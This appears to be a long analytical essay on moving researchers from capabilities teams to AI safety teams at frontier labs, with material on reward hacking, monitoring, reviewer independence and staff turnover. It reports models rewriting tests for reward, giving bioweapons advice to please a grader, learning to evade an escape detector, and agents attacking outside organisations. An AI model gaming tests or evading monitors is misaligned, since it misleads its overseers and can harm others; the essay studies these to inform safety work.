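The second type does damage when, for example, a coding task has a broken test that rejects every correct program. Of the model's many attempts, the honest ones earn nothing, but one rewrites the test and gets the reward, so training makes that behaviour more likely. After enough tasks like this, the model may learn in general that a high score matters more than doing what the developers wanted. The person who wrote the task is well placed to notice the fault because they know what a correct program looks like.

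Anthropic's experiment with 80 hackable environments supports this account. To satisfy a grader, the resulting model even gave advice on building bioweapons. Researchers ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models. None of them misbehaved to the same degree, so the environments were probably the cause. But Anthropic chose these 80 because they were hackable, and a few bad environments among thousands of sound ones might do much less harm. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

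Another of Anthropic's measures shows how a safety proposal can go wrong if its designer doesn't consider training. During evaluations, the company's detector for escape attempts blocks the attempt and ends the task. Anthropic had to modify this design for RL because if a blocked attempt earns no reward and an undetected one does, RL can teach the model to avoid detection. An RL researcher would probably see this problem early, but someone who had only worked on monitoring deployed models might not.

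One objection is that RL staff also built the defective environments, so their experience didn't prevent the faults. Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, so lack of time seems to have been a bigger problem than lack of knowledge. It found the faults partly through monitoring tools it had been developing since Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model whose tendency to reward hack it noticed only late in training. Anthropic's alignment training and RL teams now work together on the environments, which may achieve much of what a transfer would.

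Outside RL, Nanda gave 80,000 Hours four considerations that matter to the people who decide whether a frontier model will use a safety technique.

The technique has to solve a problem they care about without damaging the model's performance. It also has to be cheap to run and easy to add to existing software. He thought people often forget the last requirement.

Academic papers on safety methods often neglect how much the methods hurt performance. Suppose a monitor screens 100,000 requests for cybercrime, and 10 are criminal. It catches all 10 but also flags about 500 innocent requests, or 0.5%. If the company blocked every flagged request, it would turn away about 50 innocent requests for every criminal one. A paper that reported only the perfect detection rate would omit the reason a product team might refuse to use the monitor.

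Nanda illustrated the difficulty of adding a technique with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that researchers made obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge by strengthening one concept inside the model. He imagined doing the same in Gemini with the concept of being ethical. This would take very little extra computation, but engineers would have to alter the highly optimised code that serves the model, and everyone else who uses that code would have to check whether the change affected them. A classifier that only reads the model's written output would meet much less resistance. Someone from the serving team would know this immediately, while an RL researcher might have to ask.

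Nanda's team learned much of this by trying to get interpretability into products, not from earlier jobs on capabilities teams. People outside the labs can learn it too. Shah told Wiblin that the external research most useful to DeepMind was probably the work on AI control by Redwood Research, an independent safety organisation. Control research looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, for example by having a weaker, trusted model check the work of a stronger, untrusted one. Shah said DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood's framework influenced how he thought about evaluating the monitoring. He expected DeepMind to rely mainly on arguments of this kind, in the medium term, to show that Gemini is safe from misalignment when used internally.

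Nanda thought Redwood did well partly because its researchers talk to people at labs throughout a project. This suggests that transfers aren't the only way to produce proposals that fit a lab's needs. Still, he thought DeepMind's own safety team was much better placed than any outsider to persuade the Gemini team to adopt a proposal, since the safety team can work directly with the models and knows which tests the Gemini team cares about.

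Capabilities experience can also narrow what a researcher proposes. Nanda described a common attitude in machine learning that researchers should fix today's problems because future ones are hard to predict. He found this reasonable in many settings, but risky for safety problems that are subtle and take a long time to solve. The standard fix is to add corrective fine-tuning data, which he thought often works but wouldn't work for deception. A researcher from post-training may be very good at this fix but slow to see when it won't be enough.

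A proposal can fit the training process and still be wrong. Shah says that two or three years before his interview, people liked the idea of adding more alignment research to the pretraining data so that models could help with that research. Opinion has since moved towards filtering such material out, because it might teach a model to imitate a malicious AI or reveal how developers plan to catch it. A pretraining engineer could easily have carried out either proposal, but choosing between them required judging how a future model might misuse its training data, which is closer to alignment work.

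### Whom colleagues trust

Nanda's interview with 80,000 Hours includes the most direct testimony about trust. He said that in a company of more than about 1,000 people, leaders delegate decisions to busy people who rely on advisers, and disagreements rise to more senior people until someone can settle them. He said a safety researcher can have a large effect as a neutral technical adviser whom these decision-makers trust, and that Shah, his manager, had been very influential in this way.

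He says advisers earn trust by understanding safety, showing good judgement and not exaggerating, and he doesn't mention a record of building more capable models. He wants DeepMind's safety team to say when a claim is scaremongering, because otherwise nobody will listen when something really is worrying.

Neither Shah nor Nanda seems to have needed capabilities experience. Shah has been a safety researcher since 2017. Nanda got a mathematics degree, did three safety internships, joined Anthropic's interpretability team and then moved to DeepMind, where he took over his team after its leader stepped down. Two people at one company are a small sample, and Nanda was praising his boss, but their careers are good evidence that researchers can earn this kind of trust entirely through safety work.

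A capabilities record may help more at the start of a researcher's time in safety than later. A new safety researcher from outside has to show colleagues that their code works and their judgement is sound, while an RL engineer who transfers to a safety team has already shown this, at least to the RL team. Nanda said it is far easier to get a technique adopted by offering finished code than by asking busy engineers to write it. Those engineers would presumably be quicker to accept code from someone whose work they had reviewed for years.

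A researcher who moves from a capabilities team also knows whom to ask for information. In a discussion of Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025), one commenter, apparently Shah, wrote that information normally flows poorly in any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people. He said he hadn't thought to mention having to pester colleagues for basic facts because it was such an ordinary part of the work. A safety team that wants to monitor RL runs could save weeks if one member knows who keeps the logs.

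These advantages are probably greatest with the researcher's old team and smaller with an executive who never worked with the researcher. They help most with getting a method adopted in training. There is less reason to expect them to help with a release decision, because the people who make it may care more about a researcher's judgement of risk than about the researcher's code.

### When trust changes a decision

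Shlegeris works at Redwood, so his essay is an outsider's thought experiment. He imagines ten people who worry about misalignment at a careless, rushed company. The company lets employees start things on their own, but the ten have little political capital. All they can do is make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them, so their measures must use few resources and make almost no difference to anyone else's work. Shlegeris thinks that ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially.

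If he is right, a safety team can have some influence without much trust. Shah apparently replied that almost every useful measure disrupts someone else's work. He later allowed that the ten people might monitor the company's internal use of its models after the fact, which would disrupt only a few people. Another commenter agreed with Shah's main point, saying that engineers who have finally got something working want a good reason to risk breaking it. On this view, the ten would need their colleagues' goodwill for nearly everything, and someone who had moved from a capabilities team would start with more of it.

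The commenters also disagreed about compute. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's total. One participant said that a company might have about 1,000 researchers, which would give ten of them a claim to about 1%, and that he had argued for more because some safety work is obviously reasonable from several points of view. Shah's apparent estimate was 0.3%, since safety work needs less compute and a careless company would value it less, but he thought the ten could still do useful work with that amount. These are guesses about an imaginary company, based on the sensible idea that a team's budget depends on how much the company values its work. Experience on an RL team wouldn't by itself change how much the company values that work. OpenAI's chief scientist co-led its Superalignment team, which still struggled to get compute.

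Studies of ethics staff at technology companies also suggest that goodwill isn't enough. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people. Most were current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. They also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. The companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands.

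The ethics workers mostly found product teams agreeable. One said that everyone was happy to help. But without support from leadership, the workers lacked the authority and resources to get their recommendations carried out, so they had to rely on persuasion. Ali and colleagues identified three obstacles. Companies organised power around product launches, and might ignore an ethics measure that would delay one. Managers rewarded results they could measure, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations cut the workers off from knowledge and colleagues they depended on. People who raised problems therefore took a personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalised backgrounds.

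Rakova, Yang and colleagues had reached similar conclusions in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), an earlier study based on interviews with practitioners at companies that develop or use AI. They described incentives that worked against responsible-AI efforts and companies that mostly reacted to outside pressure. They focused on changing the structure of the organisation more than the persuasiveness of individuals.

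Neither study covered alignment or interpretability staff at frontier labs, or compared people who had built products with people who hadn't. A former RL researcher would probably find some of these obstacles easier than an ethics worker does. Reward hacking is easier to count than unfairness, and it makes a model worse at its job, so product teams have their own reasons to want it fixed. More generally, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that it is very useful to find colleagues who want a technique for reasons unrelated to safety, because they help push for it and the company then builds the software that a safety version will need.

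Transferred researchers are no better protected from launch deadlines than other safety researchers. Reorganisations may hurt them more, because their advantage consists largely of relationships with a particular team. If the company splits up a researcher's former RL team a year after the transfer, much of that advantage is lost.

Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluator METR, is sceptical for another reason. As the 80,000 Hours interviewer summarised her view, many technical people join labs hoping to influence management decisions, but this is a separate skill that takes a lot of talking to people and building agreement, while researchers spend most of their time on research. Nanda partly agreed. He said that most people who affect safety at DeepMind do so by showing that a technique works or making it cheaper, rather than by trying to steer the company themselves, and that a few senior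 people use the results to argue for changes.

Under this division of labour, an engineer who moves from pretraining can realistically contribute by supplying the evidence and working code that someone like Shah needs, without becoming a confidant of the chief executive. Their influence therefore depends on having such a person above them.

Formal rules can reduce how much persuading safety researchers have to do themselves. Nanda described frameworks like DeepMind's as creating "managed crises". When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for cyberattack skills, people at the company became much more interested in building protections before a later model reached the dangerous level. A trusted researcher who might get only sympathy before such a warning may get engineers to help after it.

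### Staying on the capabilities team

Perhaps a capabilities researcher who cares about safety can do more by staying in their present job. In the best example, the people who built the RL environments at Anthropic also repaired them, without joining a safety team. If such a researcher transfers, their replacement may be less careful.

The example also shows the limits of staying on a capabilities team, because the owners made the repairs during a company-imposed freeze. At any other time, an owner who spent a month testing old environments would presumably have produced fewer new ones than their colleagues. Someone whose main task is to improve capabilities has to fit safety work around that task, unless leaders change the priorities for everyone.

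Capabilities researchers can also put pressure on their employers over matters outside their own work. The largest example is the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces an early tally of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind. These were roughly 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their respective employees, based on LinkedIn listings.

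Leaders of capabilities research signed alongside safety researchers. The leaders included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Another OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, said he used to wish big training improvements were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. None of these signatories had to change teams to say publicly that AI might advance too fast.

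OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within about a day. This is weaker evidence of employee influence than it looks, partly because Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed the statement themselves. thezvi also points out that the signatories asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown. Endorsing the statement didn't oblige either company to delay a model or give any team more compute. The statement's clearest effect was probably to make concern about the pace of development easier to express at work, which changes what a lab regards as a problem.

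*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports more specific results at OpenAI. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at a very late stage, a bill on independent audits in California.

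Curi attributes the researchers' power to the extreme scarcity of the best ones. Competition for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep such people. Wiblin similarly argued in a podcast essay that companies fear their staff will decide the companies are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. He was urging employees to object more, so he had a reason to emphasise how well objecting works.

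OpenAI gave a different explanation for its changes. A spokesperson told Curi that the company debates a lot internally but ultimately bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology and how fast capabilities are advancing. Curi's sources close to the companies also said that executives were adapting to a political backlash and safety incidents, and had come to see some regulation as inevitable. All of these could have pushed OpenAI in the same direction. The cancelled donation is the easiest change to connect with the researchers, because some of them had criticised that group, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused it.

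Employees also can't object to what they don't know about. Wiblin criticised Anthropic for privately circulating a draft federal bill that would have made it very difficult for the government to halt the training of a dangerous model, and said the secrecy made it hard for both insiders and outsiders to object. Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the draft after heavy public criticism, so outside pressure seems to have mattered at least as much as objections from staff in this case. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 may make its staff more cautious about objecting.

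If researchers have influence because they are hard to replace, moving to a safety team could reduce it. Haegele's model of talent hoarding measures how much more a worker produces than their likely replacement. That gap also gives the worker leverage, since the company loses that amount if they resign. A lab whose executives care most about the next model would lose more if a star pretraining researcher resigned than if the same person resigned six months after moving to alignment, while still learning the work. The researcher may lose little leverage in practice, because a rival would still want to hire them for pretraining.

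Whether a researcher should move to a safety team depends on what they want to change. An RL researcher who wants to make training environments safer can often do more from the RL team, if the company gives them the time. A famous researcher can object to a lobbying campaign from any team. Moving makes more sense for work that needs someone's full attention for years, such as developing new methods of supervision or testing models for deception. People whose main task is to finish the next model are unlikely to do enough of this work.

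### Separating experience from rank and support

The effect of capabilities experience is hard to isolate because the well-known people who have it usually have other advantages too. Five of the researchers whose careers are partly public show the problem.

| Researcher | Capabilities work before safety work | Position in safety | Known influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | Yes | Co-founder, chief scientist and board member | Inspired the team's best-known study; did not secure the promised compute |
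| Jan Leike, OpenAI | None reported | Head of alignment, then co-leader of Superalignment | Led the same team, with the same shortage |
| Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind | None reported | Head of AGI safety and alignment | Very influential, according to Nanda |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | None reported | Team leader | Works on getting interpretability into products |
| Emmanuel Ameisen, Anthropic | Yes, in fine-tuning | Researcher | Lead author of a prominent paper; no public link to a company decision |

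In this group, position and support seem to matter more than experience. Sutskever had more capabilities experience than almost anyone, but his team still ran short of compute, and the shortage got worse after he lost his standing with the other executives. Shah apparently has a lot of influence without that background. Ameisen's experience may well have made him a better interpretability researcher, but that could increase his influence on the field without increasing his influence within his lab. Five famous people are too few to establish a general rule, especially since a list of famous people would leave out those who moved to safety teams and had less success.

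A fair comparison would also treat founder status differently from seniority, by leaving founders out. Founders tend to have worked on capabilities because early labs needed them to, and they have power because they founded the company. Chris Olah, for example, co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability research. If founders who work on safety get more compute than other safety researchers, their capabilities experience may not be the reason.

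Seniority complicates the comparison because capabilities work can produce it. Suppose a lab promotes an engineer for improving its models, and the engineer then moves to safety at the higher rank. Colleagues listen partly because of that rank. Comparing the engineer only with safety researchers of equal rank would hide this benefit of their earlier career. But that comparison would be right for a lab deciding whether to fill a particular senior safety post from RL or from alignment.

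Executive support can make researchers look effective whatever their background. A career safety researcher who proposed repairing the RL environments just before Anthropic's freeze would have looked very influential, while a former leading RL researcher who proposed it a year earlier might have achieved little.

A lab could measure the effect of experience better than outsiders can. It could track a year of safety proposals from former capabilities researchers and from career safety researchers of similar rank, and count how many from each group reach the training process. It would also have to judge how much each proposal required of other teams. Otherwise, the researchers with the best record might be those who propose what their old colleagues already wanted to do.

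## Whether transferred researchers remain independent

A researcher who leaves the RL team for a safety team may later have to recommend delaying a model that the RL team has spent months on. Independence is the ability to reach such an unwelcome judgement and report it without penalty. It depends partly on the researcher, who must weigh evidence the same way whoever produced it (independence of judgement), and partly on the organisation, where the people who receive the finding and decide the researcher's pay and next job must have no stake in the launch (independence of reporting line).

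A researcher can have independent judgement without an independent position, or the reverse. One who answers directly to the board may still accept an old friend's explanation too easily, while another may judge a risk correctly under a manager who cares only about the release date. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation, describes two employees who warned top executives months before the company's models attacked outside organisations. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The two employees were evidently willing to report an unwelcome judgement, but their warning had no effect.

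### Why movers might go easy on their old team

The worry about transferred researchers mainly concerns their judgement. People who change teams keep their friends and career prospects in the team they left, along with many of its assumptions. Reporting something bad about that team can harm their friendships and careers, so they tend to scrutinise it less than a stranger would.

Transferred researchers surely keep some ties to their old team. Someone who spent two years on RL will know many of the people whose environments they now review. Shared assumptions are harder to notice than friendships. If everyone on the RL team treated a certain odd behaviour as harmless noise, a former member may skip over it without feeling any pressure to. A researcher who has moved permanently needs little from their old manager to advance their career, but one on a three-month rotation will soon have that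 manager choosing their projects again.

Some findings are also harder to report than others. An RL team may be grateful to hear that an environment is broken, but it is less likely to welcome a finding that would delay a launch without improving anything customers would notice.

Reviewers may still report a finding that hurts them, because missing a fault can hurt them too and because some people are stubborn. Evidence is needed to determine whether scrutiny weakens.

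One reply to the worry about independence is that transferred researchers know where problems are likely to be hidden, and research on auditing gives this some support. IFAC, the international accountants' federation, describes a study of outside auditors who had either a long relationship with a client or a short one because of mandatory rotation. Auditors in long relationships were too trusting when they assessed how likely a client's claims were to be true, while rotating auditors were too trusting when they assessed the risk that the claims were false. Similarly, a former RL researcher might be too ready to agree that an environment is sound, yet better than a stranger at working out how it could fail. A lab could therefore ask such reviewers to look for failures rather than to confirm that a model is safe.

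*Refreshing the audit committee*, a thesis on the board committees that oversee auditing, also suggests that inside knowledge is valuable. It found better financial reporting at companies where existing board members moved onto the committee, but no such association for newly hired directors.

Another reply is that outside hires have conflicts of interest too. An alignment researcher hired from a university may hold the same kind of shares as a former RL researcher, and a delayed release could reduce the value of both holdings. But the outside hire has no former manager at the lab to please. And if no employee is fully independent, the concern extends to all of them, including the researchers who transferred.

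A safety team with no ties to the people it reviews may be ignored. The Next Web made this argument when discussing the reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team. A central team can file warnings that nobody acts on, partly because the people writing the assessments are not the people closest to the models. A transferred researcher's credibility with former colleagues may help get warnings acted on, but only if the researcher is willing to deliver them.

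### Evidence from companies that rotate their auditors

Internal auditors check their own company's accounts and controls. Like a lab's safety staff, they judge colleagues' work while on the same payroll. Many companies also use the job to train future managers, so an auditor may soon work for someone whose department they have just examined.

Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015), in *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, studied how moving internal auditors into operational management affects a company's accounts. They cite a 2009 report by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, which found that most Fortune 500 companies did this systematically. The researchers interviewed 11 chief audit executives and two audit committee chairmen to develop an explanation of how rotation might affect the accounts, then tested it on archival data.

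Companies that rotated their auditors had significantly lower financial reporting quality than companies that didn't. Some compensating controls could reduce the difference, including consistent leadership or supervision of the auditors, oversight by the audit committee, and direction from management.

This is a warning for AI labs, but it doesn't prove that rotation makes people less independent. The companies chose their own staffing models, and those that rotate auditors may take auditing less seriously in other ways. Rotation also means more auditors are new to the job, and their inexperience could lower quality even if they were all independent. A long-serving head of audit would help whether the problem was inexperience or a lack of independence.

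Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) came closer to isolating independence in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, an experiment with 79 experienced internal auditors. They varied whether the company used auditing as a training ground for managers and whether the auditors reported to senior management or to the audit committee. When auditing was a training ground, auditors who reported to management gave risk assessments closer to management's preferences than those who reported to the committee. Auditors in the training-ground condition also gave more favourable investment recommendations, as management wanted.

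Those recommendations were unexpectedly more favourable when they went to the audit committee than when they went to management, so reporting to an independent body didn't make the auditors tougher in every respect. Perhaps they were reluctant to make management look bad in front of the board.

These studies make it plausible that reviewers are less strict with people they expect to work for. They are weaker evidence of how large this effect would be at an AI lab. Accounting has detailed standards for correct accounts, but there is no comparable standard for a safe model, so a lenient safety review would be harder to detect. Because the studies concern auditors who expect to go into management, they are also a better guide to short rotations, like the one Anthropic organised in April 2026, than to lasting transfers.

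A reviewer also needs competence, because a lab gains little from an independent reviewer who can't find the fault. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015) emphasises the joint importance of independence and competence.

### OpenAI puts safety under a research executive

Mia Glaese was already OpenAI's vice-president of research and head of alignment when the company put its safety teams under her in July 2026. Her new title covered both research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head, reporting to Glaese.

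In a staff memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), chief research officer Mark Chen said that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and leaving less time between releases. In a separate statement, Chen said that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

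There is a good argument for involving safety staff early. A reviewer who first sees a model when it is finished can do little except approve, restrict or withhold it. Someone who takes part in the design can argue for a model whose reasoning people can read, which would be very hard to add a week before launch. CTech reports that Greg Brockman made a similar case in August for the changes to Preparedness, which he said would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together.

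Critics, whom The Next Web doesn't name, replied that a safety team inside research has less structural independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. When safety and research have separate heads, a disagreement between them goes to someone more senior, but a vice-president responsible for both can settle it herself without telling anyone above her. Glaese may settle such disagreements well, and her background in alignment is a reason to expect her to understand the safety side, but she also has to answer for research.

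Chen and the critics could both be right, because they describe different stages of a model's development. Safety staff may gain influence over the design but lose some of their power to stop the launch. The merger would then make it easier to deal with problems that people can see early, but harder to deal with those that appear only in the final tests.

So far, events haven't shown which effect is larger. In early August, OpenAI slowed its next model over its cyber capabilities, so someone at the company could evidently still hold a model back, but OpenAI didn't say who made that decision. The two employees' security warnings went unheeded months before the July attack, which preceded the merger, so the old structure didn't guarantee that warnings would be heeded either. Gizmodo found no direct evidence for the suspicion that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

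Auditing offers a possible compromise, because a head of audit can have two reporting lines. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* (2013) describes a survey of 554 internal audit managers in North America. In the survey, 37% said their head of audit reported administratively to the chief financial officer and 33% to the chief executive, but 73% said their functional reporting line, which usually covers the audit plan and findings, went to the audit committee. OpenAI's safety teams could likewise work under Glaese day to day but take findings about a launch directly to a board committee.

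### The dismissals of October 2026

A route to the board does little to help people who fear losing their jobs for speaking up. That fear became a public issue on 1 October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

There is no public sign that any of the three had transferred from a capabilities team. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) quotes a commentator who says Korbak and Balesni led an influential paper on monitoring models' chains of thought. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a programme manager on the safety team. Their case is therefore evidence about the position of safety staff in general, but it can't show whether researchers who transfer are softer on their former colleagues.

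Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, an AI company. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think.

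Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three fired employees wrote in a joint letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

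Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it, but IT never did. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the letter, she told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. The letter also said that the three had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

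OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter covered, and told NPR that each of the three had broken policies more than once. The company denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said employees debate safety every day, often very critically, and that it agreed with the letter's recommendations. It didn't publish details of the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

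Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot properly publish. Even thezvi, who distrusts the company's record, accepts that it could have legal or ethical reasons for staying silent. Korbak had said publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. This supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerated criticism, at least until then. But if Korbak's account of the meeting is accurate, OpenAI gave him no way to answer the accusation.

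Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, the case shows that a permanent safety post doesn't protect someone from sudden dismissal. Korbak said that the head of safety told him he was dismissed, so having a manager in safety was no protection either. The three warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which is hard to verify because people who stay silent leave no record. Their request that OpenAI set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations is sensible whether or not the dismissals were justified, because without such rules a cautious employee may avoid even the contacts that the company wants.

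### Two reviewers of the same launch

Suppose two reviewers see the same evidence about a model shortly before its launch. Automated monitors have flagged the model for tampering with its tests, and the RL team says these are false alarms. Properly checking the flags would delay the launch by two weeks. One reviewer is due to return to the RL team in three months, and the other has a permanent safety post.

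Suppose the company would lose two units of value by delaying and ten by launching with a real fault. It should delay if the chance of a real fault is above 20%, because 20% of ten is two. The permanent reviewer would use this threshold if they faced no other pressures. But the returning reviewer may also count the trouble of disappointing a future manager as one unit, which raises the total loss from a delay to three. They would then recommend a delay only if the chance of a real fault were above 30%.

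If both reviewers put the chance of a fault at 25%, the permanent reviewer recommends a delay and the returning reviewer recommends the launch. At 10% they both recommend the launch, and at 60% they both recommend a delay. The conflict of interest therefore changes the recommendation only in fairly close cases, when the company most depends on its reviewers' judgement.

The reviewers may also interpret the evidence differently. The returning reviewer might know that the RL team built those environments in a hurry, and put the chance of a fault at 40%. They would then recommend a delay even though it would hurt them personally. A permanent reviewer without this knowledge might estimate 15% and let the launch go ahead. But the returning reviewer might also have learned on the RL team to dismiss such flags, and estimate 10%.

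The dismissals suggest that the permanent reviewer is under pressure too. If both reviewers count the risk of angering their employer as another unit, their thresholds rise to 30% and 40%. A company could then remove the difference between them, and both would still be too lenient.

### Protections that would remove the difference

In 2013, Richard Chambers, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, worried about finance staff who ran internal audit for a few years before returning to finance. He thought their relationship with the chief financial officer could lead them to make a serious error, deliberately or not. FM magazine lists five safeguards that a lab could adapt for its reviewers.

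| Safeguard in auditing | Version for the returning reviewer | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage a return to the same department | Return to a team other than RL | Removes most of the career cost, but not friendships |
| Report outside the old department if possible | RL managers have no say in the reviewer's rating | Reduces pressure during the rotation, but not after it |
| Audit committee helps select and evaluate the head of audit | A board committee evaluates the reviewer | Gives the reviewer a reason to be thorough |
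| Committee pays close attention to the person's old department | A permanent reviewer rechecks findings about RL | Can catch shared assumptions |
| Assignment lasts at least five years | Long safety posts for people who judge RL launches | Makes the return too distant to matter much |

Five years is a very long time at an AI lab, and it would rule out short rotations. A simpler solution is to let the returning reviewer advise on where to look but leave the recommendation to the permanent reviewer. The lab would still benefit from the returning reviewer's knowledge of RL, and that reviewer's career prospects would no longer affect the decision directly. The returning reviewer could still keep quiet about a weakness, so the permanent reviewer should also test some areas that they didn't suggest. Likewise, someone who isn't waiting to return should judge whether a team has met exit criteria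 like Anthropic's.

Rotating the people who supervise reviewers also needs care. In April 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, had rotating leadership with one-year terms. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a spokesperson said this balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. But consistent leadership was one of the controls Christ and colleagues found helpful, and one-year terms provide little of it. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group at the time, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

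The pressure that both reviewers feel calls for other protections. Clear rules on outside contacts would help, as would written reasons for any dismissal and a right of appeal to people outside the reviewer's management. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside evaluators, who have no RL job to return to. But they rely on employees to explain the company's systems, so they will learn less if those employees are afraid to talk to them.

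Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" when employees called for better whistleblower protection. A hotline may help someone report broken rules that many colleagues know about. It offers less protection when only two people have reviewed a launch, because their managers could easily guess who called.

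## Moves out of safety work and their net effect

A lab can truthfully announce that people have joined its safety team even if the team hasn't grown, because others may have left in the same period. Gross inflow is the number of people who start safety work during a period, whether they come from another team or another employer. Gross outflow is the number who stop, whether they resign, lose their jobs or move to other work at the lab. Net change is gross inflow minus gross outflow.

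### A team that gains 15 people and stays the same size

In this invented example, a safety team starts the year with 40 people.

| Movement during the year | People | Team size afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers from capabilities teams | +10 | 50 |
| Outside hires | +5 | 55 |
| Resignations | −8 | 47 |
| Reassignments to other work | −7 | 40 |

Gross inflow and gross outflow are both 15, so the net change is zero. Reporting only the arrivals or only the departures would be accurate but would hide this. The team gained three people from moves within the company (ten in, seven out) but lost three through external hiring and resignations (five hired, eight resigned). A lab can therefore succeed in encouraging transfers and still fail to expand its safety work because it can't keep its existing staff.

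The team has also lost experience. If everyone who left was there at the start of the year, 15 of the 40 people at the end are new. If each newcomer needs six weeks to become productive, the team loses 90 weeks of work, or nearly two years of one person's time.

The result also depends on which people one counts. If four of the seven reassigned people joined another safety team at the same lab, the first team still hasn't grown, but the lab has four more safety staff. Across several labs, much of the movement cancels out. Leike, for example, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and from there to Anthropic in 2024. Each move gave one lab an alignment researcher and took one from another, so the total across the three labs didn't change.

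Hiring from a rival's safety team has the same effect. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness with base pay of up to $555,000 a year (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from a safety team at Anthropic.

Lists of departures, like lists of arrivals, are incomplete. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left OpenAI's work on AGI safety, including Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Kokotajlo said such resignations had decimated the group. He may well have been right, but the net loss depends on how many people OpenAI hired for the group or moved into it over the same months.

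### People who take up other work

Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks before release. In July 2024 the company removed him as the team's leader. It told staff he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", focused on fundamental work in reasoning, according to The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Someone who had seen the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent.

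Madry's move to reasoning research is a mixed case. It looks like a transfer from safety to capabilities, because reasoning research mainly makes models more capable, but NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reports that OpenAI told CNBC he would still do core AI safety work. According to ThePrint's *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, Altman said only that Madry was working on a new and very important research project. OpenAI took a safety leader out of his post, but outsiders can't tell how he divided his time afterwards or whether he wanted to move.

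Losing a leader can weaken a safety team even if its headcount stays the same. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Madry was the only person in a safety-focused role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous person's opinion, but if it is even partly right, replacing Madry with someone of less standing would have weakened the team.

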